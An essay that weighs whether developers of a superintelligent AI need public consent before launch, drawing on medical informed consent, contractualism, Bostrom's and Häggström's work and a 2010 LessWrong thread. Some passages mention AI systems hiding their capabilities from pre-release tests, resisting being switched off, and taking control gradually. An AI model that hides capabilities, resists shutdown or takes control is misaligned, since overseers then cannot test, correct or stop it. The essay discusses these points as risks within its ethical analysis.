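# Whether AI developers need public consent before launching a powerful system, and what waiting for it would cost

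## What a launch is, and what asking the public could mean

Some AI developers say they are building systems that could outperform people at almost every kind of mental work. Supporters hope such a system would cure most diseases and greatly lengthen human life. Critics, and some of the developers themselves, warn that it might kill everyone. Either outcome would affect about eight billion people, very few of whom work for an AI company. Whether a developer may put such a system into operation without their agreement is a question for political philosophy and medical ethics as much as for engineering. People die every day of causes that a successful system might remove, so delaying it to gather agreement may also lead to deaths.

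### The system, the risk and the date

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a system about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues for waiting, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that matches the smartest humans across essentially all domains, acts on its own for more than a month at a time, runs at least five times faster than a human, can be copied easily and costs less than human labour. Many such copies working together would come close to what other writers call superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, avoids precise definitions, saying that his argument does not depend on where the line falls. The question of permission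 does not depend on it much either, as long as the system is powerful enough both to transform medicine and to overpower the people who made it.

Suppose a company has finished building a superintelligence, and its directors must decide when to *launch* it, that is, put it into wide operation. They could do so tomorrow, in a year, in twenty years or never.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. If alignment fails, the system pursues some other end, with abilities that no person can match. Under this definition, a system that faithfully carries out the wishes of the company's directors counts as aligned, but everyone else might still have good reason to refuse it, since they would then live under the directors' wishes. So there would be something to ask the public about even if the system were perfectly safe.

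The *catastrophe probability*, often written P(doom), is the chance that a launch kills everyone. It is conditional on the launch, so someone who expects governments to forbid every launch can put it at 50 percent and still think that humanity will probably be fine. It excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. It also depends on when the launch happens. Bostrom assumes that the probability falls gradually as safety research continues, which is why the company has any reason to wait.

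Nobody can calculate this number from past launches, because there have been none. It has to be estimated, and estimates vary widely. According to Bostrom, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the arrival of superintelligence would mean almost certain doom. The company's own engineers might put the risk at 5 percent. A company that wants to tell the public the risk therefore has to decide whose estimate to give.

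Companies probably won't launch a powerful AI system at a single moment. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a launch may instead be a continuous, distributed process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. He treats it as a single event because this shows the structure of the choice more clearly, and he expects the same considerations to apply to more complicated cases. This seems reasonable for his purpose of weighing the risk of a launch against deaths from ordinary causes, since the same risks and benefits can be spread over several years and compared in the same way.

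The simplification matters more for permission, because it is much harder for people to approve or refuse a gradual launch than one on a set date. If the company gives its system first to fifty hospitals, then to a few governments and then to everyone, the public has to know which step to refuse. By the last step, a refusal may have little effect because the hospitals can no longer work without the system. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, raises a related worry that humans might lose influence over the future gradually, over several years, and that this might already have begun. The date to watch would then be the point of no return, which can come well before any visible takeover. In that case, a vote held just before the launch could come too late to prevent the loss of control.

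Gradual release also has an advantage, because people who agreed to one step can watch what happens and refuse the next, whereas a single irreversible launch gives them only one chance to answer. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The company with its finished system in the data centre is at that pause, which is the last convenient time to ask anyone for consent.

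### Four ways of asking

Suppose the directors have set the launch for 1 June and decided that they ought to "involve the public". They could mean any of four things, which would give the public very different amounts of power.

*Informing* people is the least demanding way of asking them. The company announces the date, publishes its estimate of the probability of catastrophe and explains what it hopes to achieve. It doesn't need a response, and the launch goes ahead on 1 June even if all eight billion people object. Informing people still has some value by itself, because those who know the date can protest, go to court or press their governments to step in. Every other way of asking also depends on people being informed.

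*Consultation* means asking people for their views while keeping the decision. The company might run surveys and hold hearings in many countries, and learn things its engineers had missed. For example, it might hear that hospitals need three months to prepare, and move the launch to 1 September. But it can consult people in good faith, hear from seven in ten that they would rather wait ten years, and still launch on 1 September without their permission.

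*Informed consent* is a person's voluntary permission, given with understanding and with the power to refuse. If one patient refuses surgery, the surgeon can still operate on others who consent. An AI company can't do the same with a launch, because it would reach the people who refused as well as those who agreed. If the company needs each person's consent, a single refusal stops the launch for everyone, including a dying patient who desperately wants it to go ahead.

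*Collective consent* avoids the veto. A group gives permission through a procedure such as a vote, and the result binds those who voted against, who then run the same risk as those who voted in favour. Someone must first decide who belongs to the group, how large a majority is enough and which options are on the ballot. The options can change the result. A voter who must choose between launching on 1 June and never launching may well choose 1 June, but might prefer to wait if the ballot also offered a date ten years away.

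These ways of asking the public differ as widely in how long they take as in how much power they transfer. The company could publish an announcement in a day and complete a survey in a few weeks. A vote of all adults on Earth would need institutions that do not exist, and unanimous consent would very probably never come. Any claim about the downsides of asking the public therefore applies only to a particular way of asking.

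Public appeals on the subject often leave open how the public would decide. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, quoted in EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, lists "strong public buy-in" among the conditions for lifting a prohibition, and either a run of favourable opinion polls or a referendum could count as that. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* proposes that humanity should "collectively choose to wait", which could mean a treaty among a few governments or a world vote.

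The ways of asking also address different complaints. Information and consultation mostly help the company decide well, because it learns more and outsiders can catch its mistakes. Consent, whether individual or collective, bears on *legitimacy*, a decision-maker's right to decide for others, which the directors could lack even if they picked the best possible launch date.

### The exchange of December 2010

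An early version of the dispute took place on LessWrong in December 2010, in a thread titled *Best career models for doing research?* The thread began with a reader asking whether part-time freelance journalism would leave more time for research than a university post. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, hoped at the time to see a "Friendly" AI built, roughly what people now call an aligned one, and part of the discussion turned to how frightening he would be if he succeeded.

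One participant found Yudkowsky much less frightening than before, because he had given up the belief that superhuman intelligence brings superhuman morality. A second was not reassured, and wrote that Yudkowsky still held ethical views that other people might find abhorrent and would be dangerous to those people if he were powerful. A third, who disagreed with Yudkowsky on much of this, answered that a future Yudkowsky made would probably still be pleasant enough to live in. The second commenter replied with the example of a man whose partner concedes that he meant well and that things turned out well, but is still angry because he did not ask. The man can usually end the quarrel by promising to ask next time, but someone who launches a superintelligence will not get another chance to ask.

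This complaint is purely about legitimacy, since it would stand even if the intentions and the result were good. It also highlights how a launch differs from most decisions people make for one another, since an apology and a change of habits can't repair the wrong.

The commenter then attributed to Yudkowsky the view that no path to a good outcome allows for consulting most people beforehand. The commenter called for looking harder, and said there had to be a path on which people could feel they had given "informed consent to both the project and the timetable". Anything else, in the commenter's view, was morally wrong. The commenter wanted an AI to count as "Friendly" only if its makers had also created it in a friendly way, and suspected that this extra requirement would make the problem easier to solve.

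Asking for consent to the timetable as well as the project was a shrewd addition, because people might agree that somebody should build a superintelligence one day and still refuse a launch on 1 June. If they approve only the project, the developer still chooses the date, and therefore how much risk everyone runs.

The demand came from a worry about prediction. Yudkowsky, as the commenter understood him, gave people in the distant future the same weight as people alive now, and because there would be far more of them, their interests would nearly always outweigh those of people alive now. On that view, even saving a starving child today might not justify a day's delay. The commenter cared mainly about the present and the near future. People with different values can often strike a bargain, but only if each can foresee roughly what the other will do, and nobody could foresee what a man would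 do if his decisions depended on consequences centuries away. On this argument, a right to be asked protects people against a decision-maker whose reasons they cannot check.

One participant objected that public consensus on a launch would take months or years, during which someone else might release an unfriendly AI and millions of people would certainly die of other causes. Making people feel involved, the participant said, was "emphatically not worth the cost". This is a serious objection, but hardly anyone would trade millions of lives for a feeling of involvement. The participant did not address the harder question of whether actual permission could be worth that loss. By then the discussion had moved from consultation to informed consent, then to public consensus, and then to a feeling of involvement, as if these were all the same thing and required the same sacrifice.

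The other reply questioned the word "feel". This participant suggested that the commenter surely wanted people to *give* their consent, and asked whether the wrong was that people didn't feel consulted or that nobody had consulted them. People can easily be mistaken about whether they were consulted. Through good advertising, a company could leave millions feeling that they had agreed to a launch on 1 June when nobody had told them the probability of catastrophe. A voter on the losing side of a fair referendum may feel ignored even though her vote counted as much as any other.

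The commenter gave way in stages. The commenter first changed the tense, saying people should feel that they *are giving* consent, because assent matters far more before the event than after it. The commenter then described strongly preferring an open and inclusive process, but for reasons more political and practical than moral. One should let people take part, "if only to avoid being trampled". When the questioner accepted this and withdrew the correction, the commenter admitted having mostly meant "morally" at first, and thanked the questioner for helping to make the position less self-righteous.

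Retreating from the moral claim to the practical one changes what the company owes. If the demand is practical, meant to head off a backlash, a convincing show of consultation works as well as a real one and takes less time. The company may also disregard the demand whenever the backlash looks manageable. If the demand is moral, a show of consultation adds deception to the original wrong. The questioner had only asked whether the claim was moral or practical, and had given no reason to abandon the moral one. So the thread left the moral claim undefended but not refuted.

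In the thread, a critic paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that prior consultation was impossible. "Impossible" could have meant that there was no time to ask or that people would say no. The second is a very different excuse, because it means launching despite expecting a refusal. In a discussion of his research institute's strategy, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky started from the view that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI. That view explains why a small group might feel obliged to act alone, and it fits the paraphrase, but it is different from the claim that consultation was impossible. By 2025 his position was far from that of someone impatient to launch. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Bostrom summarises, he and Soares call on governments to prohibit advanced AI worldwide.

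The case for speed has changed as well. The commenter of 2010 feared a man who would sacrifice living people for future ones. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future generations and argues from the interests of people who already exist, of whom 170,000 die every day by his count, so distrust of calculations about the far future doesn't answer it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more guarded than this suggests. In a preface to the forum version, he warns that working out the best timeline all things considered requires weighing other important factors that the paper does not cover.

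A complete calculation would give the directors the date on which a launch would serve people best, but they could accept that date and still doubt whether they have the right to choose it. They might also be sure that they must ask permission first, yet find that people are dying while they ask. Do they need anyone's permission, and if so, whose and what kind? How many lives would be lost, and how much risk added, while they wait for it?

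## Informed consent: from one patient to everyone alive

Medicine has detailed rules on when one person may risk another's life. For much of its history, physicians gave little weight to the patient's permission, and an ancient text in the Hippocratic tradition advises them to conceal most things from the patient. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, declared the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential", and over the twentieth century informed consent also became the core of ordinary clinical ethics. If an AI company obtained informed consent from everyone alive, that would resolve most doubts about its right to launch a powerful system.

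### The doctor's conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid when she has the capacity to decide, the doctor has told her the relevant facts, she understands them, and she agrees voluntarily. Without valid consent, a doctor may not intervene substantially in an adult's body, even if doing so would help both the patient and other people. Suppose the company with the finished superintelligence tried to meet the same standard before its launch on 1 June.

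Disclosure would be difficult but possible. Courts have judged doctors' disclosures by what the profession customarily tells patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know given her own values. AI developers have no settled custom to follow and can't tailor an explanation to eight billion sets of values, so they would have to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know. That would include the probability of catastrophe and who estimated it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Häggström adds that testing before release cannot settle how dangerous a system is, because no finite set of tests covers every situation it will meet and a clever system might hide what it can do. This uncertainty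 need not rule out consent. Medicine accepts consent to treatments with unknown side effects if they are unknown only because the science is at an early stage. Developers could truthfully say that estimates of the risk vary widely and that they can't tell who is right.

Understanding looks harder to secure. Volunteers in ordinary drug trials often misread risk statistics, and many overestimate what the trial will do for them, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. A promise to cure most diseases would invite that mistake on a huge scale. But requiring full understanding would also invalidate consent to much ordinary surgery. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophical paper, argues that a person need only understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the request is for. A herder who has never used a computer could meet that requirement.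 She would have to know that a company wants to switch on a machine that may cure most diseases or may kill everyone, and how to say no.

The company couldn't dismiss her refusal as ignorant, either. If a competent patient refuses a safe operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him, his doctors still may not operate. His refusal stands, even though the same misunderstanding would have invalidated his consent.

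Many people lack the capacity to consent to a launch. About two billion are under fifteen, and many adults have dementia or other conditions that prevent them from deciding. In medicine, a parent or another proxy can decide for such patients. A launch could follow the same rule, but a dying mother who wanted the launch would be risking her child's life as well as her own.

The dying mother's consent may also not be voluntary. If she has six months to live and the launch is her only hope, she has no decent alternative to saying yes, and some philosophers think such "no choice" situations undermine consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same reasoning would forbid giving an unpleasant life-saving drug to anyone who would die without it, which can't be right. One proposal is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's does.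 On that account the mother can consent freely, but healthy people might be less free. Suppose the company urges them to approve its launch because a more reckless rival is about to launch anyway. If the company's own race with that rival created the danger, it has helped to take away the safer option of waiting.

A launch cannot meet one condition of informed consent, the power to refuse, because it would also affect people who said no. Research volunteers can leave a trial at any point, but people who agreed to a launch could not withdraw if the system resisted attempts to switch it off.

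Medicine doesn't always require full informed consent. A nurse can draw blood from an outstretched arm with little explanation. Governments also change traffic rules, which affects how many people die on the roads, without asking each citizen. Robust consent matters more when an intervention is risky, far-reaching and controversial, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and works without supervision. All of these conditions apply strongly when a company launches a powerful AI system it stands to profit from. The launch resembles a change in traffic rules in that it affects everyone at once, but voters can't remove the company's directors as they can a government that sets bad traffic rules.

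### The taxi driver and the veto

Häggström starts with a taxi driver who sees a canal bridge begin to lift and asks his three passengers, all from one family, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability of catastrophe from that release, the possible gains and losses were both vastly greater, and almost nobody had been given the chance to refuse, whereas the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

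OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence about whether the risk was acceptable, since a driver who takes a 1 percent risk of crashing usually arrives safely too.

Refusal is easy in the taxi story because the benefit is trivial. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the only hospital is across the canal. Jumping might be sensible, and he may beg the driver to try. His two relatives would also be risking their lives, so the driver still ought to ask them. If they refuse, the driver can let them out before he accelerates, but the AI company has no way to spare the people who refuse from the risk.

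Without that option, respecting every refusal means that one refusal prevents the launch, so a rule of unanimous consent amounts to a ban. Suppose that only one person in a million refused, which would be far more agreement than free elections produce. Out of eight billion people, 8,000 would refuse, and any one of them could stop the launch. If each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the probability that nobody refused would be about e<sup>−8,000</sup>, a decimal point followed by more than 3,400 zeros. For even odds of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be less than one in 11 billion.

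*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, reaches the same result with a more violent thought experiment. Someone is about to press a button that launches a powerful and fully aligned AGI. All eight billion people visit one by one, and each hears a calm explanation of what will happen, then receives a gun and permission to shoot the person at the button. The author guesses that this person would be dead before the hundredth visitor.

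Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would amount to prohibiting projects that affect many people, and would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson also objected that engineers usually can't say precisely whom a project will affect, and that a request for consent presents people with a finished proposal when they may want a say in which proposals get written. The first objection hardly applies to a launch, which affects everyone alive. The second does apply, because people who can only accept or reject a 1 June launch can't ask for a narrower system or a different owner.

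Häggström gives up the medical notion of consent but still thinks the companies need permission. He wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw no such elections. His demand rests on more than the danger of extinction. He argues that even a successful programme would wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society, and that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everybody.

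Jukka Varelius, another philosopher whom Häggström cites, thinks informed consent can apply to collective decisions. He would keep the veto where it fits and otherwise give each person decision power in proportion to what she has at stake. A landowner, for example, couldn't veto the use of a plot that means nothing to her if other people needed it to survive. This works well when some people have much more at stake than others. A launch would put nearly everyone's life at stake, so the rule either comes close to one person, one vote, or leads to a dispute over whether a dying patient who might gain centuries has more at stake than a healthy child who might lose decades.

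In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong asks what would make deliberately altering the climate legitimate. He agrees that nobody could collect explicit consent from everyone a climate project would affect, and that people couldn't opt out of some schemes, but he denies that this alone makes such schemes illegitimate. He thinks the demand for explicit consent comes naturally to people who believe in participatory democracy, where everyone subject to a decision should take part in it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. This is a fair correction, but it supports a parliament's decisions more than a company's, because people who accept their parliament's authority haven't thereby accepted that of an AI company's board.

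It is also doubtful that humanity could consent as a single body. Speakers at *The 13th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2021) distinguished distributed consent, which builds on the linked choices of individuals, from group consent, which a group can give as one agent only if it is unified and robust enough. Eight billion people with no shared procedure for making decisions do not meet that condition, though a club with a constitution might. The speakers were discussing social media data, where the limits of individual consent appear on a smaller scale. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a collective approach to consent is worth exploring, because the data of different users are often interlinked.

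### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and offers a medical one. A patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, he can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds he gains many healthier years. Declining the operation is also dangerous, and Bostrom thinks the same is true of declining to launch.

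This is correct as a point about risk, since people who never get a superintelligence will still die. But the comparison favours those who want the company to ask permission. In Bostrom's own description, the patient decides whether to have the operation. The company corresponds to the surgeon, who may be right to recommend surgery but still needs the patient's agreement. Bostrom uses the comparison to show what kind of gamble a launch is, and he doesn't claim that it gives a developer authority to launch. When a critic on LessWrong worried that readers would come away with the surgery metaphor and a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, Bostrom replied that he saw the paper's standpoint as one possible component of a more plausible view.

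A launch would also involve eight billion patients. Bostrom says that the right choice depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much he discounts future years, how much better his life would be after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. People differ greatly in these respects. A man of 82 with heart failure may want the launch tomorrow, while his healthy 20-year-old granddaughter can wait decades for a safer one. In a hospital he could have the operation without her having it too, but a launch would affect them both at the same time.

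The 2023 forum post has an example closer to an unrequested launch. Its author, who is nearsighted, imagines being seized in a dark alley, drugged and given laser eye surgery by a stranger. The operation succeeds, but the author, like the angry partner in the 2010 thread, still objects to having had no choice. A commenter answered that the most basic version of this argument would also condemn industrialization, and that people in a liberal society are free to build and sell technologies within the law. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks every unrequested change is an act of aggression. But the commenter had explicitly set alignment aside, and the possibility that the AI system kills everyone is the main reason to treat its launch differently from the introduction of the steam engine.

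Doctors sometimes operate without consent. If an unconscious woman will die without immediate surgery, and nobody can learn her wishes or reach her family in time, the surgeon may go ahead. Since so many people die every day, the whole world might seem to be in her position.

Urgency alone doesn't create this exception, though. The surgeon may act because the woman can't answer and nothing suggests that she would refuse. If a conscious Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her doctors must respect the refusal even if she will die without the blood. Most adults can answer, and the company could ask many of them within a week. Cancer and heart disease are urgent for each patient, but the company could still ask the patients what they want. Anyone who might die during a month of voting could vote on the first day. The exception would cover a launch only if there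 were no time to ask anyone, as might happen if a hostile system were hours from release and only the company's own system could stop it.

Researchers in emergency medicine also run risky experiments on people who can't consent in time, because many physicians believe the field could not otherwise advance. The researchers then owe those patients some substitute for consent, such as an explanation afterwards, but a failed launch of a powerful AI system would leave nobody to receive one.

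### Permission that nobody gave

If the company can't obtain actual permission, it may claim that people would have given it. This *hypothetical consent* is a sensible guess for the unconscious woman, because most people in her place would want to live and there is no sign that she is an exception. The company has less excuse for guessing, since it can ask people. Even if it guessed correctly that most people favour the launch, it would still lack the consent of those who don't.

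In a more ambitious version, philosophers consider what rational people would accept under fair background conditions. Wong reports a standard objection that nobody has actually agreed to anything, so it is unclear where the authority to bind them comes from. If it comes from the values built into the imagined conditions, the company might as well appeal directly to those values instead of consent.

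The answer can also depend on the conditions under which people are imagined to choose. Suppose they choose a launch policy without knowing their age or health. If they maximise expected years of life, as in Bostrom's simplest model, they will accept a large risk of catastrophe for a chance of living for centuries. If they give extra weight to the worst outcome, they may wait. Wong doubts that people with incompatible views of a good life would accept any single set of conditions for geoengineering. An AI launch could divide them even more deeply, since some people think nobody should abolish death.

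Future generations can't give actual consent. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) concludes that informed consent provides no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants inherit. If the same holds for launching a powerful AI system, future people's inability to consent is no reason to permit or forbid the launch, and anyone who wants to protect them has to argue from their interests instead.

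Another proposed substitute is to count the hundreds of millions of people who use AI products as having consented to what the companies are doing. Wong calls this kind of reasoning *implied consent*. It treats people's behaviour in one situation, such as the risks they accept as buyers, as permission for something similar. He objects that people may apply different values in a market than elsewhere, and that their values may change over time. The method also gives power to the experts who decide whether two situations are alike.

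A student who asks a chatbot to check her grammar has accepted a tool she can close, which is very different from accepting a system that might overpower everyone. She may use the chatbot only because her classmates do, and she may not know that its makers are working towards such a system, or that some of them think it could kill her. Actions can express consent when people share a convention about what those actions mean, as when a patient holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe, but no convention makes using a chatbot a way of consenting to superintelligence.

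The argument from use also leaves out the billions of people who have never used a chatbot. If using one is what gives consent, they haven't consented. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots. The chatbots' later popularity doesn't answer that complaint for people who don't use them.

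### Risking lives without permission

So the company will not get everyone's consent, and nothing else seems to substitute for it. But people put one another at risk every day without asking, so the lack of consent doesn't necessarily make a launch wrong. Wong distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the justification owed to each person it puts at risk of serious harm, and even a legitimate decision-maker would have to provide that justification.

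One view is that everyone has a right against such risks. The right must start at some threshold, above which a person needs either consent or a very strong reason, because if it covered every risk, nobody could drive to work. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. A 10 percent chance of killing someone is above any threshold that people apply to one another in ordinary life. Some would allow the risk if the company compensated those it harmed, but a failed launch would leave nobody to compensate. The long and healthy lives that the company can promise would come only if the launch succeeded.

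Hansson has proposed a different test, under which a person may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving passes because drivers accept danger from one another in return for imposing it, and all of them get to travel. A launch fits the test poorly. A farmer in Malawi would run the same risk of extinction as the company's directors, but she imposes no comparable risk on them and has no share in their profits. She would have less to object to if she had a secure claim to the new medicines and a say in the rules, both of which the directors could offer her before they launched.

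Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. People's complaints are compared one by one, and many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. When an act carries risks, the verdict can depend on whether complaints are measured before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a disease will kill one child in 1,000, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in 100,000. The vaccine makes every child safer *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome, so no child has grounds to reject it. But vaccinating a million children kills about ten of them, and judged *ex post*, by what actually happens, each of the ten has as strong a complaint as any of the thousand whom the disease would have killed. Without adding up complaints, it is hard to explain why the ten should give way.

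The ex ante test for a launch depends on each person's prospects. Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and would quickly cure most diseases if it succeeded. The man of 82 with heart failure may well have a better chance of being alive in five years if the company launches now. His granddaughter, if she lives in a rich country, has roughly a 0.3 percent chance of dying in those five years without a launch, and the launch would raise it to about 10 percent. Over her whole life, she may still gain more from the launch than from never having a superintelligence. But if safety research would soon make a launch much less dangerous, she would do better to wait, so she has a strong complaint against launching on 1 June.

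Judging ex post normally protects the unlucky few, but here it may count in favour of launching. The vaccine case is hard because the vaccine will almost certainly kill somebody, although nobody knows who. The launch, by contrast, has a 90 percent chance of killing no one and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Delay is the option with near-certain victims, because people whom a successful launch might have saved will die of ordinary diseases in the meantime. An ex post contractualist could reply that a person whom the company kills has a stronger complaint than a person whom it fails to save. She could also deny that anyone has a duty to rescue some people by endangering all the others.

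Scanlon also gave weight to precautions. In a passage quoted in *Risks and impositions*, a philosophy forum thread, he considers someone who is seriously injured despite other people's care. Those who benefit from the activity may answer that they took enough care, and that a stricter rule would constrain their lives unacceptably. A company that had met a demanding standard of care could say the same. Häggström thinks AI developers are nowhere near that standard. He argues that the burden is on them to show that the risk is small before a release, and that they can't do so with their present tests.

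In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the name *Faust parameter* to the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He suggested that this is a matter of individual judgement and put his own at 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that so many other things threaten to wipe out humanity that the hope of AI preventing them is worth a risk of that size.

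A 2 percent risk of death for eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million risk comes to 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. He doesn't treat the 8,000 as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. That doubt hardly applies to a 2 percent risk, which is large enough for people to plan around in ordinary life. Counting future generations would make the toll far higher. With 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people, an estimate he takes from Bostrom's earlier work, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. He now considers that argument an impractical detour when the people alive today are themselves in danger.

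A Faust parameter also describes only the risk one person would accept. If Aaronson's limit is 2 percent and his neighbour's is 0.1 percent, he would accept a launch with a 1 percent risk. His willingness gives her no reason to accept a risk above her own limit.

Häggström also warns that the risk would be taken repeatedly. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable again for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49 percent. The total risk would be smaller if the individual risks were closely linked, because surviving the early releases would then be evidence that the later ones were safe. Aaronson's 2 percent covers continued AI development as a whole, and spreading it evenly over 35 independent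 releases leaves about 0.06 percent for each. To keep the total within 2 percent, a company would need to know how much of it rivals had already used and have some way to stop them from using the rest.

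## Whether a majority can decide for everyone

If consent had to be unanimous, one person could block a launch, so anyone who still thinks developers need permission has to say how much agreement is enough. In his 2026 essay, Häggström says it is reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before the most momentous action in human history. He also complains that Bostrom's paper on timing contains "not a word about consent", which he takes as a sign of a shockingly elitist mindset.

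### From everyone's permission to most people's

Häggström gives the proposal only a few lines, but the argument behind it seems to run as follows:

1. A launch would risk the life of everyone on Earth and transform the lives of those who survived it.
2. Nobody may do that to people without their permission.
3. Permission from literally everyone is too much to ask, because requiring it would amount to a ban.
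4. Permission from a solid majority is the least that a developer should obtain instead.
5. No developer has obtained it, so no developer may launch.

Häggström's argument is weakest where it moves from needing everyone's permission to needing only most people's. If the other patients on a ward vote three to one that a woman should have an operation, the surgeon still may not operate without her consent. Häggström has to explain why four billion votes for a launch should bind someone who voted against it.

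The usual reason for letting a majority decide is equality. Two neighbours who disagree about launching a system can't each have their own way, because they will either both live with it or both live without it. Giving each person one vote on a shared outcome avoids treating anyone's judgement as worth more than anyone else's. That is a good reason to prefer a majority's decision to that of a board of directors, but it doesn't show that the majority may do whatever it likes to an individual.

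Häggström asks for a majority "at the very least", which makes his claim easier to defend. He claims that a launch most people oppose would be wrong, and leaves open whether majority support would make it right. If most people refuse, the directors can't excuse the launch by saying they only fell short of unanimous consent.

His charge against Bostrom is accurate about the paper but less fair to Bostrom's work as a whole. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) observed that the project would expose all humans to risk whether or not they consented. Their example was a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They argued that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They also proposed that policymakers consider compensating people for the risk itself.

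Bostrom noticed the lack of consent, and his remedy was to share the gains. Sharing them is worthwhile, but it can't replace permission. Someone who stores explosives in his cellar and sends all his neighbours a monthly cheque still hasn't asked them whether they want to live beside explosives.

Häggström also worries about paternalism. He expects most people to be appalled by an offer of life to the age of 1,000 in return for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. An advocate of speed might reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, and launch the system for their own good. Bostrom lists several reasons why what people say they want may differ from their narrow self-interest. They may have different beliefs about the risk, love a grandchild, care about future generations, give the answer that sounds respectable, or make a mistake. Only some of these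 are reasons to discount a vote, because a grandmother who votes to wait for her grandson's sake has not misunderstood her own interests.

### Who would vote

Häggström presumably means a solid majority of those able to vote, but someone still has to decide who they are. Read literally, his standard requires a solid majority of all eight billion people. If that means 60 percent, a launch needs 4.8 billion votes. About 2.4 billion people are under eighteen, so some 86 percent of all adults would have to vote yes.

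Many political theorists answer with the *all-affected principle*, under which a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control. He adds that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of political inclusion, which ties the vote to membership of a state. If the US Congress licensed a launch, the standard view would give a voice only to Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people at risk.

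*Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that geography was only ever a stand-in for how much people interact. People who live near one another usually deal with one another often, deeply, on many matters and with near certainty, which gives them reason to make decisions together. Distant people can now affect one another just as strongly, so the same reason supports giving them votes too. A launch would happen only once, but a single encounter with an oncologist, to use the chapter's example, can matter more than a thousand ordinary encounters. A Californian AI company's system could likewise transform or end the life of a farmer in Malawi who had never dealt with the company before.

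On a rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, the people bound by a law should have a vote on it. This seems to exclude the farmer, because a licence to launch would not require her to do anything. She could answer that a superintelligence able to enforce its owners' wishes everywhere would soon subject her to their rule.

The all-affected principle is known to be circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes. The political theorist Robert Goodin avoided this by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which in practice lets nearly everyone vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. *Equity, Social Justice,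 and the All-Affected Principle* describes the three most common objections as versions of the complaint that the principle is unworkable, and defends it as a standard for who is entitled to be included, separate from any theory of how to organise a state.

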